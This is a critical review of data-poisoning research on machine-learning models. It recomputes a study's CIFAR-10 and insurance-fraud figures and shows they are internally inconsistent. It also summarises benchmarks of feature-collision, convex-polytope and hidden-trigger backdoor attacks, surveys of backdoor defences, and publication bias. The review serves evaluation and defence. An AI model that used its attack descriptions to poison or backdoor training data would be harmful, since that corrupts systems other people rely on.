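Kure and colleagues trained ResNet50, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10. They poisoned the "cat" and "dog" classes by swapping 500 images and flipping 5% of labels. The network's accuracy was 92.3% with clean data and 65.1% with poisoned data.

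The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 in each class, so the clean model made 770 errors and the poisoned model 3,490, an increase of 2,720. Only 2,000 of the images show cats or dogs. Even if the clean model had classified all of those correctly and the poisoned model none, these two classes would have lowered accuracy by only 20 points.

The poisoned model can't have misclassified every one, because its F1 scores were 0.58 for cats and 0.55 for dogs. For cats, the F1 score is

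F1 = 2 × cats recognised / (cats in the test set + images called cats)

The model calls at least as many images cats as it correctly recognises. If it recognises c cats, an F1 score of 0.58 therefore requires

c ≥ 0.29 × (1,000 + c)

which gives at least 408 cats. The same calculation gives at least 379 dogs. The model therefore misclassified at most 1,213 cats and dogs, and at least 2,277 of its errors were on the other eight classes, where the clean model made at most 770.

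Kure and colleagues also report that confusion between cats and dogs rose by 320%, to 4.2 times its earlier level. Since there were at most 1,213 such errors after poisoning, there were at most 289 before. The increase accounts for at most about 9 points of the 27.2-point drop in accuracy.

None of this proves the drop is impossible. A damaged network might classify birds and ships as cats, which would lower both the F1 score for cats and overall accuracy, but it's hard to see why mixing up cats and dogs would cause this. One passage mentions noise added to the images, and "dog" and "trunk" (presumably truck) labels replaced with "cat". Including trucks still wouldn't explain the drop, because even if the model misclassified every truck, it must have made at least 1,277 errors on the seven remaining classes.

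It is also unclear how many labels were changed. The 5% could mean 2,500 of all 50,000 training labels, which is a quarter of the labels on cats and dogs, or only 500 of the 10,000 cat and dog labels. Either way, most cats and dogs kept their correct labels. The reported drop is about twice the drop that the strongest optimised poison caused in a ResNet-18 at a 3% ratio. Simple label flipping at that ratio lowered the same network's accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

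### The fraud result

The fraud detector was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, and the dataset contained a million insurance claims. Kure and colleagues don't name the source of the claims or say how many were fraudulent. They report these figures:

| Measure | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 74.5% |
| Recall (share of fraudulent claims caught) | 88% | 47% |
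| False-positive rate (share of legitimate claims flagged) | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| Precision (share of flagged claims that were fraudulent) | 79% | 38% |

The missing fraud share can be worked out. Let s be the share of test claims that are fraudulent, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The model is right about a fraction r of the fraudulent claims and 1 − f of the legitimate ones, so

accuracy = s × r + (1 − s) × (1 − f)

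Rearranging gives

s = (1 − f − accuracy) / (1 − f − r)

For the clean model, this is

s = (0.995 − 0.972) / (0.995 − 0.88) = 0.023 / 0.115 = 20%

and for the poisoned model,

s = (0.972 − 0.745) / (0.972 − 0.47) = 0.227 / 0.502 = 45%

Both models should have faced the same test claims, so the two shares should match. If 20% is right, the poisoned model's recall and false-positive rate imply an accuracy of

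0.20 × 0.47 + 0.80 × 0.972 = 87.2%

and the drop is 10 points instead of 22.7. A model that called every claim legitimate would be right 80% of the time on such a test set, more often than the reported 74.5%.

The reported precision doesn't fit either. Precision is

s × r / [s × r + (1 − s) × f]

At a fraud share of 20%, the calculated precision is 98% for the clean model and 81% for the poisoned one, but the reported values are 79% and 38%. Raising the fraud share to 45% for the poisoned model widens the gap, because its calculated precision rises to 93%.

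Any three of the four measures determine the fraud share, so a reader can calculate it four times, leaving out a different measure each time, and check whether the results agree.

| Measure left out | Fraud share, clean model | Fraud share, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 20% | 45% |
| False-positive rate | 8% | 20% |
| Recall | 4% | 25% |
| Accuracy | 2% | 4% |

The answer for each model depends on which measure is left out, and it varies far more than rounding could explain. So for each model, either at least one figure must be wrong or the figures must come from different test sets.

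The two shares are closest when accuracy is left out, and the reported margins of error cover the remaining gap. The true accuracy drop would then be only about 3 or 4 points. But the poisoned model's F1 score for legitimate claims would be about 0.98, while Kure and colleagues report 0.85. The published drop could also be right, because both reported accuracies fit if 20% of claims were fraudulent, the clean model's precision was really 98%, and the poisoned model's false-positive rate was about 19%. Neither the paper nor arithmetic alone shows which numbers are wrong.

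A flaw in the procedure might have contributed. The published workflow poisons the data before splitting it into training and test sets, so some test labels may have been wrong too. But flipping 5% of the labels in both classes would raise the fraud share from 20% to only 23%, well short of 45%.

Khan and Abusager also trained random forests on data with 5% of the labels flipped at random. On a clean test set, the forests lost 0.55 points of accuracy on handwritten digits and 0.70 on pictures of clothing. Even with 20% of labels flipped, they lost no more than 0.75 points. The comparison is imperfect because this was a small study of images in ten classes, whereas in fraud detection each example has only one possible wrong label, so flips can't spread over several. But a loss more than 30 times larger at the same poisoning rate needs an explanation, and Kure and colleagues don't give one.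 They also report in their abstract that defences restored accuracy by an average of 15–20%, but their results section contains no experiment with a defence.

### Questions for any study

Most of these problems are visible without rerunning an experiment. A reader of any reported accuracy drop can ask:

1. Is the dose a ratio or a share, and a share of what? The phrase "5% of labels", for example, can mean 500 labels or 2,500.
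2. Did the researchers train the clean and poisoned models for long enough? If they stop early, slower learning can look like lasting damage.
3. Were the test labels clean? Flipping 5% of the labels in a two-class test set lowers a model's measured accuracy from 97.2% to 92.5%, even if nobody has touched the model.
4. How many times did they repeat the experiment, and what changed between runs? A margin of error covers only the things that varied. Changing the starting parameters shows nothing about how the result depends on the choice of poisoned examples. Kure and colleagues give margins but not the number of runs.
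5. Could the poisoned inputs exist? In the 2023 experiments by Lu and colleagues, poison limited to valid pixel values did much less damage.
6. What did the attacker know? In the 2018 attacks on filtered linear classifiers, the attacker knew even the test set.
7. Did the developer use a simple filter, and did the attacker try to evade it? A filter can look very effective against poison that nobody designed to get past it.
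8. Is the figure an average or the best case? The result for the worst-hit subpopulation, for instance, is a poor guide to a typical one. The words "up to" usually mean that the figure is a best case for the attacker.

The answers determine which situations the reported accuracy drop applies to, but a poor answer doesn't make the result false. For instance, an attack that uses impossible pixel values still shows how far poisoning can shift a model in principle.

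### The same attacks under common conditions

Differences in experimental conditions can easily outweigh differences between attacks. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues showed this for targeted attacks and backdoors on image classifiers in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020). They recreated the original experiments for four attacks, then changed one condition at a time. Their figures are success rates (how often the model gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer), so they can't be compared with accuracy drops.

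Many ordinary choices by the developer weakened the attacks. Two of the attacks, feature collision and convex polytope, make the network represent poisoned images much like the image the attacker wants misclassified. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images, a standard practice, cut the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 51% and of convex polytope from 88% to 19%. Replacing an older network with a ResNet-18 cut the success rate of a hidden-trigger backdoor from 69% to 18%. Feature collision worked only 7% of the time when the target image was a mirror image of the one the attacker had prepared for.

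The original tests were also narrow. The feature collision tests mostly involved getting a plane classified as a frog, and the convex polytope tests used only ships and frogs. Success rates changed greatly when Schwarzschild and colleagues chose pairs of classes at random. The original CIFAR-10 test of the hidden-trigger backdoor on random pairs had only ten trials, which gives a success rate of 69% a standard error of about 15 points.

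The benchmark used the same rules for every attack. The attacker could poison 1% of the training images and change each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 over 100 trials per test.

| Attack | Original conditions | Benchmark, pretrained network known to the attacker | Benchmark, pretrained network unknown to the attacker | Benchmark, network trained from scratch |
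|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | not recreated | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Witches' Brew | not recreated | not tested | not tested | 26% |

All four recreated attacks did far worse under the common rules. Two newer attacks did better, though bullseye polytope depended heavily on the attacker knowing the network. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that many published methods posed no practical threat but some recent ones were cause for concern.

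In one study, the success of the attacks varied with no consistent trend when the training set changed size but the poison share stayed at 1%. The percentage alone is therefore not enough to describe how much poison was used, and two attacks tested at 1% on datasets of different sizes are not comparable.

#### Later evaluations

Studies that share a benchmark can still report different results. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* tested Witches' Brew, also known as gradient matching, which it chose from the attacks in the 2020 benchmark. On CIFAR-10, again with 1% poison and networks trained from scratch, the attack succeeded 78.94% of the time, compared with 26% in the earlier tests. The later attacks all targeted planes and used only ResNet-18, with 40 passes through the data. The earlier figure averaged over random targets and three kinds of network, two of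 which the attacker hadn't seen, with 200 passes. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap, and neither study isolates the cause.

Success rates also varied widely around the 78.94% average. The attack succeeded in all eight trials for 58.67% of the 900 combinations of target image and wrong class, but in fewer than 40% of trials for 17.44% of them. Images that a clean network classified correctly throughout training were harder to poison. For planes, attacks on the most reliably classified images succeeded 47.28% of the time, compared with 93.83% for the least reliably classified.

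The researchers recommend testing attacks on the hardest images, which they call a worst-case evaluation, meaning the worst case for the attacker. A developer who wants to know how much damage an attack could do needs the results for the easiest images, so a study should report both. The researchers' method of finding those images didn't consistently predict attack success on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes.

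How well a defence appears to work also depends on how it was tested. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a much harder set of photographs. Few researchers tested their defence against an attacker who knew about it. Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 new experiments and found that how well the defences worked varied substantially with the setup. For federated learning, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, built a common test for 15 attacks and 17 defences because earlier evaluations had used inconsistent settings.

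These benchmarks do little to help compare accuracy drops in models trained in the ordinary, centralised way. The 2025 survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* reports that researchers still used different datasets and measures, and that the field urgently needed standard ones. For now, the safest comparisons are between attacks tested side by side in a single study, as in the 2022 experiments by Lu and colleagues.

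### Which results get published

Published figures might not be typical, even if every one is correct. An attack that lowers accuracy by 20 points makes a better paper than one that lowers it by 0.2 points. If researchers abandon weak attacks or leave out the datasets where an attack failed, the average published effect will be too large.

Selective publication can make poisoning look more damaging than it is. Suppose an attack lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points on average, and results vary between experiments with a standard deviation of 2 points. If researchers publish only drops of more than 4 points, they will publish about one experiment in six, and the average published drop will be about 5 points. Even if every published drop was reported accurately, a reader who averages them will overestimate the effect by a factor of about 2.5.

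*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison that measured this kind of selection in psychology. Of 152 standard papers, 96% reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the outcome. The two groups may have tested different kinds of hypotheses, so selection may not explain the whole gap.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations from fluid mechanics and related fields. In 76 of them, the researchers claimed to beat standard numerical methods, but in 60 of those 76 they had compared their method with a weak baseline. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard method performed better in seven.

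None of these figures is about data poisoning. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI researchers seldom publish negative results, and *Position* (2024) describes incentives in machine learning that favour positive ones. It is reasonable to infer that poisoning research has the same problem because its incentives are similar, but this inference is not based on a count of unpublished poisoning experiments.

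A researcher proposing an attack benefits from a large accuracy drop, while one proposing a defence benefits from a small drop once the defence is in place. Researchers can also publish papers showing that a threat was exaggerated, as with the 2021 reassessment of federated learning. Selection of results probably inflates the reported strength of both attacks and defences, but the published record doesn't show by how much.

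Researchers have a legitimate reason not to publish a failed attack. It proves little, because the model may be robust or the attack may be badly designed. The very small drops reported for neural networks before 2023 turned out to be mostly the result of weak attacks. One well-documented success is enough to show that an attack is possible, however many failures went unpublished, but a reader needs the failures too to estimate how much accuracy a typical model would lose.

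Repeating measurements partly checks for selection. When other researchers measured the 2022 attack by Lu and colleagues again in 2026, it had almost exactly the same effect on digit images but only about half the original effect on colour photographs, where the networks or their training differed. Two comparisons are far too few to estimate a general bias. A better test would be to rerun a random sample of published attacks on datasets chosen in advance and publish every result.
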